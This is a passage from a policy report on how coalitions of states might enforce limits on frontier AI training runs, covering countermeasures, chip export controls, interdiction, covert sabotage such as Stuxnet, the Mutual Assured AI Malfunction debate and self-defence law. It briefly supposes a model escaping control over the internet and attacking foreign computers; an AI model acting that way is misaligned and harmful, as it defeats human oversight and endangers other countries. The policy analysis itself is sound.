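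Their paper also acknowledges that governments almost never mention this right when they impose sanctions. Its author was not neutral, because the EU needed a defence for its own measures. China, Russia and several African and Asian states have warned that powerful countries would abuse such a right. Western governments disagree among themselves too: Estonia, Poland and the Netherlands have supported countermeasures by uninjured states, whereas France has rejected collective countermeasures and Canada has said that state practice does not yet support them against cyberattacks.

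Lim and Mitchell, in *Neutral Rights and Collective Countermeasures for Erga Omnes Violations*, conclude that current law does not rule out countermeasures by a coalition. They also note that most non-Western states did not join the sanctions on Russia. A coalition can probably make a respectable legal case for countermeasures, but it should not expect other governments to regard their legality as settled.

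An AI treaty could avoid much of this argument. Under Article 42, a breach injures every party if it radically changes the position of all of them with respect to carrying out the treaty. The usual example is a disarmament treaty, because each state gives up its weapons only if the others do the same. A limit on training would work much the same way. If the treaty stated this clearly, a small party without an AI industry could take countermeasures as an injured state.

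### Russia's frozen reserves

In February 2022 the G7 countries and the EU blocked access to roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. This was one of the largest financial penalties ever imposed, and Russia could not use its veto as a permanent member of the Security Council to prevent it.

Lawyers disagree about whether the freeze needed a justification. State immunity protects a central bank's property from foreign courts, but may not protect it from an order by a government or parliament. The European External Action Service found that the EU had treated its ban on transactions as compatible with immunity. Other lawyers think immunity covers any restriction on the property, in which case the freeze would have to be justified as a countermeasure.

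Confiscation is harder to defend because Russia would lose the money permanently. Kamminga (2023), in *Confiscating Russia's Frozen Central Bank Assets*, argues that uninjured states could still lawfully confiscate the assets as a countermeasure to make Russia end its aggression. But if Russia stopped the war and paid for the damage, it would be entitled to get the money back, and governments might already have spent it in Ukraine.

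The EU has been more cautious. In 2024 it decided to use the profits from the frozen assets for Ukraine, and the G7 agreed on loans of about $50 billion to be repaid from them. All EU governments had to agree to renew the freeze every six months, so any one of them could have released the money by refusing. In December 2025 the EU placed the freeze under an emergency power that requires only a qualified majority, over the objections of Hungary and Slovakia. A few days later its leaders failed to agree on a larger loan backed by the assets.

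The freeze did not make Russia end the war. Russia's breach was also far clearer than an AI breach is likely to be. The General Assembly had voted overwhelmingly to condemn the invasion, while a coalition acting against a training run might have only satellite images and a whistleblower.

### A state that has made no promise about AI

A state that never joined the treaty can carry out the same training run without breaching it. Other governments therefore cannot take countermeasures, which are lawful only in response to a breach, but they can use retorsion or trade restrictions that fall within a treaty exception. For example, they can refuse to sell the state chips, but they cannot suspend its airlines' treaty rights just because the run is dangerous.

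A coalition could argue that the state running the programme has breached the customary duty to prevent serious harm to other countries. In the *Trail Smelter* arbitration, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage that fumes from a smelter had caused in the United States. The modern duty requires due diligence, which means that a state must take reasonable precautions but need not guarantee that no harm will occur.

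The International Law Commission's separate articles on preventing cross-border harm, also from 2001, cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm. They require a state to authorise such activities in advance, assess the risk and notify countries that might be harmed. But they cover only harm through "physical consequences", such as pollution or a burst dam. This makes them hard to apply to the loss of control a coalition might fear, such as a model that escapes over the internet and attacks foreign computers.

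A state can breach some of these duties before any harm occurs. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken the law by building a road along a river shared with Nicaragua without assessing the environmental risks, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A coalition could similarly argue that a government must assess the risks of a very large training run before allowing it.

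The missing assessment may be the coalition's best available argument, but it would achieve less than the coalition wants. Costa Rica's only penalty was the court's declaration that it had acted unlawfully. A countermeasure against an AI developer's government would have to aim to obtain the assessment, and the state could comply by producing one and continuing the training run. The coalition would also have to persuade others that a rule from environmental law applies to software, even though experts disagree about how likely the feared disaster is.

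### Who controls the supply of computing power

Withholding chips is therefore an obvious form of retorsion against a country outside the treaty. The table shows the main suppliers and how soon a buyer would probably notice a cut-off.

| Supply | Main companies | Main locations | Effect of a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands, with German optics | Over years, as the buyer tries to build new factories |
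| Manufacture of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | Within months, when deliveries stop |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | Within months, or later if the buyer has stocks |
| Design of AI chips | NVIDIA, AMD, Google | United States | Within months, unless the buyer has its own designs |
| Rented computing power | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Data centres worldwide | At once, for runs on their machines |

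*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with nuclear technology. Each sensitive nuclear item on the main export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips are the most advanced AI chips, so governments could restrict these without interfering with phones and washing machines.

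The small number of suppliers also gives each supplier country something close to a veto over the embargo. If South Korea keeps selling memory, other countries' restrictions on memory achieve little. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers, despite a joint Western embargo. The committee that ran the embargo, CoCom, needed unanimous approval for exceptions, so one objection could keep a ban in place. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and needs consensus to add items to its lists. The United States and its partners have therefore introduced some recent controls under their own laws.

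Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement in which suppliers would sell advanced chips only to countries whose AI safeguards an international agency had certified. It would begin with a registry of chips, which could rely on reports from only six companies. Audits would follow, and then chips that could help prove their own location by answering a coded message. If a reply took too long, that would suggest someone had moved the chip. Countries that failed certification could regain access by improving their safeguards, so the agreement would reward cooperation as well as punish non-compliance.

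Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, makes a related proposal in Persuasion (June 2026). Countries that had agreed to prohibit superintelligence would use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against outsiders that tried to build it. He warns that better algorithms and more efficient hardware may eventually make the resources needed to build superintelligence too small to monitor.

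Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to a similar plan from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in which democracies would share chips with one another and deny them to adversaries. Ryan doubts that such a group could see what outsiders were doing or persuade them that its rules were legitimate. Monitoring is a serious problem because a country that has lost its chip supply has little reason to admit inspectors. Belfield's conditional access addresses this better than a permanent ban would. Ryan would rather give authority to a body that extends beyond one coalition and involves the UN. But if that body needed the Security Council to enforce its decisions, it would face the veto again.

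### Export controls on China

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. The Netherlands had already kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China, and in 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments added controls on other equipment. In December 2024 the United States extended its restrictions to high-bandwidth memory.

American policy on who may buy chips has changed several times since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy freely and limited sales to most other countries. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for China, in April and dropped the Biden rule in May. That summer it allowed H20 sales again in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

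In December 2025 Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent. The Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to consider applications case by case. It required tests in the United States and limited sales to half the number sold to American customers. The H200 has the same maximum speed as the H100 for training at 16-bit precision, so 100,000 H200s would be enough for this report's example cluster. The Chinese government can still keep the chips out even if the United States licenses their export.

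These changes weaken the case for chip controls as an AI safety measure. The US government has treated access to chips as a matter of trade and strategic advantage, available at a price, and has never made it depend on how safely the buyer trains its models. A government facing a similar embargo could reasonably hope to negotiate an end to it without stopping its AI programme.

Smuggling weakens the controls further. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The range is wide because nobody can count the chips directly. Their median estimate was 140,000, which would more than fill the example cluster, although the smuggled chips were of several kinds and went to many buyers. Stopping suspicious shipments at sea might help, but it also raises legal questions.

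A developer can also rent chips abroad. Chinese companies have used data centres in Southeast Asia that contain American chips they could not lawfully import. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to let the government control such remote access. Governments can restrict finished models too. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to stop foreign nationals using two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. Such restrictions can stop a country from using somebody else's model, but not from training its own.

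China is also making more of its own chips. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. On paper a 910C has nearly 80 per cent of an H100's computing speed, so even Kessler's lower figure could mean about 160,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips are harder to use for large training runs, and shortages of advanced memory limit production. But an embargo on chips alone probably could not keep China below 100,000 H100-equivalents.

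China can also retaliate. It dominates the refining of rare earths, which manufacturers use in magnets, motors and some chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them, then suspended the controls after Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month. The United States also suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A coalition that embargoes a large economy has to expect similar retaliation and bargaining, and some members will suffer more than others.

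### Before and after the cluster is built

An embargo works best before the target has its chips. A country that cannot buy or make 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot build the example cluster, and may have to do a smaller run or a much longer one. With a cluster a tenth of the size, the 29-day run would take about 290 days, which would give investigators more time to find it.

Once the cluster exists, stopping further deliveries has little effect on a run that is about to begin. The owner would lose access to spare parts, but chips do not fail fast enough for this to matter. Meta reported that faults in processors or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model 220 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If faults occurred at the same rate in the example cluster and each permanently disabled a chip, which is surely too pessimistic, the cluster would lose about 0.7 per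 cent of its chips during a 29-day run and about 9 per cent in a year.

Belfield points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because newer ones quickly make them obsolete. Rapid obsolescence helps a coalition keep a rival behind the leading developers. It is less useful for enforcing a fixed safety limit, because an old cluster can still perform 10^26 FLOP, and better algorithms may let it train a more capable model with the same computation.

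Rented computing power is an exception. If an American cloud company operates the data centre, the US government may be able to order the company to stop the training run, even if the data centre is in another country. The developer could save a copy of the partly trained model and continue elsewhere, but only if it found enough chips. A government that expected such an order would therefore prefer to own its chips.

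### When a penalty would deter a state

If a coalition can no longer deny the chips, it can threaten a penalty. In a simple model, a state that cares only about expected gains and losses will refrain from the run if

p × L > G.

Here p is the probability that the coalition detects the run, L is the penalty the state expects if the run is detected, and G is the gain the state expects from the run. L should allow for the chance that the coalition detects the run but cannot agree on sanctions. The numbers in the table are invented.

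| Situation | p | L ($ billion) | p × L | G ($ billion) | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial gain | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 | Yes |
| The same gain, with poor detection | 0.3 | 50 | 15 | 20 | No |
| An added 5% chance of a $5 trillion prize | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 270 | No |
| The same prize, with a much larger penalty | 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 270 | No |
| Weaker chips cut the chance of the prize to 0.5% | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | 45 | Yes |

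With an ordinary gain of $20 billion and a penalty of $50 billion, the coalition needs more than a 40 per cent chance of detecting the run, which might be achievable. But if leaders believe the run has even a small chance of giving them a decisive economic or military advantage, the expected gain far exceeds the penalty. In this example, even a $300 billion penalty, comparable in size to Russia's frozen reserves, would be too small unless detection were certain, and then it would only just be enough.

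The problem is probably worse than the model implies. A state that won a decisive advantage might be able to force the coalition to lift its sanctions, so it would discount the penalty it would face if it succeeded. It might also fear that a rival would win that advantage if it held back, which makes restraint less attractive.

Chip denial instead reduces what the state can expect to gain. In the last row of the table, weaker hardware cuts the expected value of the prize from $250 billion to $25 billion, and a penalty of $100 billion is then enough. Persuading leaders that the run endangers their own country could have an even larger effect. If they thought it carried a 3 per cent chance of a $10 trillion disaster at home, the expected loss of $300 billion would exceed the expected gain of $270 billion, and they would have no reason to proceed. But no coalition can count on this, because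 the people who order such a run are likely to be those who worry least about the danger.

### How often sanctions have worked

The best-known count of sanctions cases, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott, Elliott and Oegg, 2007), judges about 34 per cent of cases since the First World War at least partly successful. It scores each case from 1 to 4 for how far the target changed its behaviour and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores and counts a result of 9 or more as a success. Sanctions succeeded more often when the goal was modest (51 per cent) than when it was to weaken the target's military potential (31 per cent), a goal perhaps closer to stopping an AI programme.

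An earlier edition had counted 40 successes in 115 cases. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), the political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of these, or about 4 per cent of all cases. He attributed 18 of the others to military force, found no real concession in eight, classed six as trade disputes and considered three impossible to judge. Elliott replied that the original study had asked whether sanctions contributed to a result, whereas Pape asked whether they could achieve it without force.

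Pape's question is the more relevant one for a coalition that has ruled out war. But his figure may understate how often threats work, because a state that gives in early never faces sanctions and may not appear in the data. Nicholas Miller found evidence of this in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). He argues that the threat of American sanctions has discouraged countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The sanctions the United States did impose usually failed, because the governments they targeted had already decided they could withstand them.

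South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on American protection, gave up sensitive nuclear work under pressure from Washington in the 1970s. Pakistan continued its enrichment programme even after the United States cut off aid over it in 1979. Washington restored the aid when it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. A coalition could face the same problem over AI if one of its members came to need the target's minerals, money or military support more than it feared the training run.

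## Interdiction and sabotage

If a supplier sells the chips anyway, or smugglers get them past customs, a coalition can still try to intercept them on the way, which governments call interdiction. Once the chips are running, its members could sabotage the data centre or the training run, probably in secret. Interdiction mostly relies on powers states already have over their own ships, ports and airspace. Sabotage is much harder to justify because it takes place on another state's territory without its permission.

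### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped the *So San*, a ship carrying missiles from North Korea to Yemen, after a tip from American intelligence. On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the country that registered it, has authority over it. The Spanish could board because North Korea's register listed no ship of that name, and a warship may board a vessel that appears to have no nationality.

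According to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018), the inspectors found 15 complete Scud-type missiles and 15 warheads, but Spain and the United States had no legal basis to seize them. Yemen said the missiles were its own and reportedly promised not to pass them on, so the two governments let the ship go.

Partly in response, President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. It is an informal arrangement for stopping shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related materials. Eleven countries started it and 105 had joined by June 2018, though China, Pakistan and South Africa had not. Interceptions don't require a vote in any council, so no state can veto them.

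The initiative gives its participants no new legal powers. They agreed in 2003 to do the following as far as national and international law already allow, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *Statement of Interdiction Principles* (2018):

- search suspicious ships that fly their own flag, and "seriously consider" letting other states search them;
- stop and search suspicious ships in their own ports and coastal waters, or make a search a condition of entry;
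- make suspicious aircraft in their airspace land for inspection, or refuse them passage beforehand;
- inspect suspicious cargo that changes ships or planes on their territory, and seize any banned goods they find.

The United States has signed agreements with 11 flag states to speed up consent for boarding ships at sea. They include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which have the largest registered fleets by tonnage. The flag state typically has two hours to refuse. Permission to board does not necessarily include permission to keep the cargo, and government ships and planes are exempt.

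Consent worked well in the case of the *BBC China*. In October 2003 this German-owned ship was carrying uranium centrifuge parts, made in Malaysia, from Dubai to Libya through the Suez Canal. The United States reportedly asked the shipping company to divert it to the Italian port of Taranto, where inspectors searched it, so nobody had to board it at sea against its flag state's wishes. Two months later Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. But it had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, so it is hard to say how much the seizure contributed.

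It is unclear whether the initiative deserves credit for the seizure. Some Bush administration officials cited the *BBC China* as a success of the initiative, while others described it as a separate operation. American officials also claimed about two dozen joint interceptions between April 2005 and April 2006, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they might have happened without the initiative.

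The Security Council can give states stronger powers, as it did when it set up inspections of North Korean cargo. But a permanent member can weaken such a resolution as well as veto it. In 2004 the Council passed Resolution 1540, which ordered all states to control materials for weapons of mass destruction. American drafts had called on states to "interdict" shipments if necessary. China objected, and the final version calls only for cooperation against illicit trafficking.

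Without the Council's authorisation, a warship can board a foreign ship in international waters only with the flag state's consent or under an old exception, such as the one for stateless ships. American forces relied on that exception when they boarded the *Davina*, a sanctioned ship they accused of helping Iran, in the Indian Ocean in June 2026, according to DVIDS's *USINDOPACOM Conducts Maritime Interdiction Operation in International Waters* (2026), a US military release.

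### Intercepting AI chips

The 2003 principles would not cover most AI chips, because they concern countries and groups trying to acquire or transfer chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Chips for a training run meant to design a biological weapon could perhaps count as "related materials", but chips for an ordinary frontier model would not. A coalition could set up a similar arrangement for AI without a treaty, but its members would still need national laws that let officials seize the cargo. The easiest legal ground for a seizure would be a breach of export controls, such as false papers about the buyer. Interdiction would therefore mostly help to enforce an existing embargo.

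Chips are also easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 12,500 servers in the example cluster would weigh about 1,600 tonnes. Roughly 20 large cargo flights could carry them with their packaging, and smugglers could spread them over many more. No state has a general right to force down a foreign civil aircraft over the high seas. A plane flying directly from the seller's country to the buyer's may never enter another coalition member's airspace, so the best chance to stop it may be before take-off.

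Refusing passage can work when the route crosses a cooperative country. It can work even against a government aircraft, because such aircraft need permission to enter foreign airspace. In August 2008, India reportedly turned back a North Korean plane bound for Iran after an American request, although India had not joined the initiative.

Officials who find chips in a shipment still have to decide whether they are going to a forbidden programme, which is harder than it was with Libya's centrifuge parts. A coalition that stopped every suspicious shipment would often be wrong, and under the law of the sea a ship's owner can claim compensation if the suspicion that led to a boarding proves unfounded.

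If the developer rents computing power abroad, there is no cargo to intercept, because only code and data cross the border.

Interdiction helps most if the developer's country belongs to the treaty, because the treaty could require its parties to let others inspect their ships and planes. If the country is not a party, other states still may not inspect its ships on the high seas without its consent. A permanent member could avoid inspection by using government transport, and it may not need foreign chips.

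### When sabotage breaks the law

No treaty deals specifically with sabotage in peacetime. Lawyers instead ask how much damage an operation did and what the state behind it was trying to achieve.

The UN Charter forbids the use of force, which includes any operation whose effects resemble those of a conventional attack. Wrecking machinery in a data centre could qualify, even if the saboteurs used only software. Ruining a training run without damaging equipment probably would not, although France and a few other states leave open the possibility that a cyber operation with no physical effects is a use of force.

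An operation that falls short of force may still violate the ban on intervention, which prohibits coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Whether to train a model seems to be such a matter for a state outside the treaty. A treaty party has given up some of that freedom, so its claim of unlawful intervention would be weaker.

States disagree about whether international law prohibits cyber operations that are neither forcible nor coercive. In 2018 Britain's attorney general said he was not persuaded that international law contains a separate rule on sovereignty for cyber activity. France said in 2019 that any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state may breach its sovereignty. Germany accepts that there is a rule but does not count negligible effects as a breach. In 2024 the African Union said that any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems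 on another's territory is unlawful.

Physical sabotage on foreign soil is more clearly unlawful. In 1985 French agents sank the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in a New Zealand harbour, killing a photographer. France at first denied involvement. Both governments later asked the UN secretary-general to settle the matter, and he ruled that France should apologise and pay New Zealand $7 million.

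The table applies these rules to a run in a state that has not joined the treaty.

| Operation | Use of force? | Forbidden intervention? | Breach of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the developer's files | No | Probably not | Yes for the African Union, no for Britain |
| Spoiling the run without physical damage | Probably not | Quite possibly | Probably for France and Germany, no for Britain |
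| Destroying chips or power equipment | Probably, if the damage is serious | Probably | Yes for most states |

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, American law professors, are more permissive in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*. They think that if the United States corrupted the data China uses to develop AI, this would be unlikely to count as force and, if carefully designed, might not count as intervention either. But they accept that it may be coercive if the United States intends to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China. A coalition trying to stop a training run would usually have that intention.

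They also conclude that Chinese AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, and is usually not an unlawful intervention in American affairs. The United States therefore could not normally justify sabotage as self-defence or as a countermeasure.

If a treaty party carries out a training run that the treaty forbids, its breach might justify a countermeasure, but secret sabotage is hard to reconcile with the duty to announce a countermeasure in advance. Britain argues that cyber countermeasures do not always require notice, since a warning could expose sensitive capabilities. But a countermeasure must aim to make the target comply with its obligations, and a government that mistakes sabotage for a technical fault does not know that another state is pressing it to comply.

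### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. News reports have attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges out of service around the turn of 2010, apparently because of the worm. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) puts the share of vulnerable centrifuges affected at 11 per cent, a figure probably based on these numbers.

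The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials put the delay at 18 months to two years. But sceptics pointed out that Iran replaced the damaged centrifuges within months and that its production of enriched uranium rose during 2010. Iran still had thousands of centrifuges when it accepted limits on enrichment in 2015, after years of sanctions and negotiations.

The same proportion of damage would matter much less to a training run. If saboteurs disabled 11 per cent of the example cluster's chips on the first day and the rest kept working, the run would take about 33 days instead of 29. A fault that ruined the whole run halfway through would delay it by about two weeks if the developer had to start again, and by less if the developer had saved a sound copy. Sabotage would have to be repeated or far more destructive to cause a delay like the one American officials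 claimed for Stuxnet.

According to the Lieber Institute, no state has described Stuxnet as a use of force. Iran's president said in November 2010 only that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 guide by independent experts to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that the experts agreed it was a use of force but disagreed over whether it was an armed attack. Iran's restraint may have had little to do with the law, since a government that says it has been attacked admits weakness and faces pressure to retaliate.

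### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could stabilise relations between AI powers. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side dares to attack because the other could still destroy it. Their argument has four steps:

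1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate its rivals. If it lost control of the system, the rivals would be in danger too.
2. The rivals lose in either event, so they would rather disable the project than wait.
3. They are able to do so, because frontier AI needs very large data centres that are hard to defend.
4. Each government knows this, so none makes a bid for dominance.

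"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that begins with spying and rises through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Strikes are probably unnecessary, according to the paper. It recommends that governments explain this ladder to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities and accept inspections. It also advises against fortifying data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty by which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other.

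The threat of sabotage works only if a rival can see the dangerous project and reach it. Both sides must also recognise the point at which sabotage becomes likely, and the sabotage must not start a war. Critics doubt that any of these conditions would hold.

**Visibility.** Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a state might hide its data centres or spread the work across several sites. Even if a rival found them, it might not be able to tell how dangerous the AI was. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government could miss the advance that matters or sabotage a harmless project. MIRI adds that developers themselves cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do.

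Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade states to accept them. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can threaten to respond. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it doesn't help states direct their threats more accurately.

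Hendrycks and colleagues make a good case that data centres are currently vulnerable. They estimate that burying one would take three to five times as long as building it normally and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It is less clear whether sabotage would stop a project or only slow it down. MIRI expects mostly delays. In the war games the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects and both continued to make progress. War games are weak evidence, but the result fits the experience with Stuxnet.

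If sabotage often fails, a state may still find it worthwhile to try. Suppose a project costs C, success is worth V, and sabotage stops it with probability q. Ignoring any further punishment, the state gains on average from trying if

(1 − q) × V > C.

If a project cost $50 billion and were worth $250 billion, to use invented figures, sabotage would have to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time to deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related objection from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), that a state has little reason to give in to the threat of sabotage because it would lose essentially the same thing, its programme, by stopping voluntarily.

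Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. A determined state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also think threats tied to particularly risky methods could steer developers towards safer ones. These claims are much more modest than the original one, that a state should expect its rivals to disable its project before it is finished.

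Some research published in 2026 favours protecting AI assets over keeping data centres vulnerable. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) looks for ways to reduce the frequency and severity of hostile acts against American AI assets. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI industry more resilient so that conflict becomes less attractive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes resilience and mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If governments followed this advice, a rival would find sabotage harder and would be less confident in its threat to use it.

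**An agreed threshold.** A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps, none of which may seem to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues single out an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that the recursion might move too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence can work with vague limits. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit.

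A vague rule is perhaps tolerable between two governments that talk constantly, but it works poorly when many states are supposed to enforce it. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at advanced chipmaking or the concentration of chips in data centres, because outsiders can observe these more easily. This would also require states to give up some harmless uses of advanced AI.

A state planning sabotage has to consider how the victim will respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore decide that attacking an American project was more dangerous than letting it continue, and Washington might dismiss a Chinese threat as a bluff. The risk of escalation also depends on the wider relationship between the two countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026)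 warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that misjudgements could lead to escalation, and suggest that countries with weak AI industries, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting a rival. They think a known sequence of limited responses would be safer than improvised attacks. This seems reasonable if the sabotage would happen anyway, but if governments would otherwise hold back, publishing the sequence might make sabotage seem normal and lead to more attacks.

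### Whether secret sabotage can enforce a common rule

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a theory of how rivals protect themselves, whereas a coalition claims to enforce a rule on everyone's behalf. Secret sabotage is hard to reconcile with that claim, because other governments cannot check the evidence and the target cannot dispute it. Other governments also cannot tell whether the saboteurs wanted to prevent a disaster or to help their own companies. The countries best able to sabotage a frontier training run will often have frontier developers of their own.

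Keeping sabotage secret would be easier to defend if a treaty body with majority voting had already publicly found a breach, and every party knew beforehand that sabotage might follow. The saboteurs could then hide their methods while the reasons for acting remained public. Stuxnet met these conditions only in part. The Security Council had publicly ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, but it had not authorised sabotage, and no government claimed to be enforcing the order. If the target had never joined an AI treaty and a veto blocked the Council, saboteurs would have no such order to cite.

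Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which would let several states stop a project together. This would be much closer to common enforcement than secret sabotage is, but the state running the project would have to accept the switch first.

Secret operations also do little to make future sabotage lawful. Customary law develops when states act believing they have a legal right to do so, and other states can accept or reject that claim only if they know about it. A coalition that denied taking part in an operation could hardly cite it later as a precedent.

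## Armed force and the right of self-defence

A coalition that cannot stop a programme by interdiction or sabotage may consider bombing the data centre. If a veto blocks Security Council authorisation, the coalition has to rely on self-defence. Article 51 of the Charter preserves this right "until the Security Council has taken measures necessary to maintain international peace and security", so a veto that prevents such measures does not end the right. But the right arises only "if an armed attack occurs", and it is hard to identify a state that a training run attacks.

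### The conditions for self-defence

In its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the most serious uses of force, judged by their scale and effects. Sending armed bands across a border can qualify, but giving weapons to rebels does not, although it may still be unlawful. A state can therefore suffer an illegal use of force without gaining the right to respond with force.

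Under customary law, force must also be necessary, so a state may not use it if peaceful means would work. It must be proportionate too, and lawyers usually judge this by what it takes to end the attack.

The court applied these tests strictly in the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003. The United States had destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. The judges held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible, and found its evidence insufficient. They also asked whether Iran had specifically meant to harm American ships. They doubted that destroying the platforms was necessary, since the United States had never complained to Iran about military activity on them. A coalition that bombed a data centre would also have to prove its case, and a court might ask whether it had first demanded that the run stop.

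A state acting in self-defence must report immediately to the Security Council. If it does not, the International Court of Justice may take the failure as a sign that the state did not believe its own claim. Other states may join in the defence only if the victim has declared that it is under attack and asked for their help, so a coalition cannot claim to be defending a country that has not asked. If an AI system threatened everyone, however, each member could claim to be a victim and would need no request, which would remove a useful check on false claims.

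### Four views on how early a state may act

*Taming the Doctrine of PreEmption* points out that even after an attack, a state has to predict that the attacker will strike again before it can call more force necessary. The dispute is over whether a state may act on a prediction alone, without a prior attack.

On the strictest view, a coalition may not use force against an AI programme before an armed attack, because Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, take this position. When the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, wrote in 2005 that Article 51 covers imminent attacks, the movement replied that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret the article.

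Annan's view has wide support among Western governments and goes back to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Supporters of this test often cite Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, which followed a build-up of Egyptian troops in Sinai. The precedent is awkward because Israel initially said that Egypt had moved first.

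A third group of states treats an attack as imminent if a state is about to lose its last good chance to prevent it. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, set out this approach in 2012 for attacks by armed groups such as al-Qaeda. He listed five factors:

- how immediate the threat is and what kind of threat it is;
- how probable the attack is;
- whether it belongs to a continuing pattern of attacks;
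- how much harm it is likely to do;
- whether the state will have another chance to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The Obama administration adopted these factors in December 2016, and Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, endorsed them a month later. But Britain had already set a limit in 2004, when its attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, told Parliament that international law does not authorise a pre-emptive strike against a threat more remote than an imminent attack.

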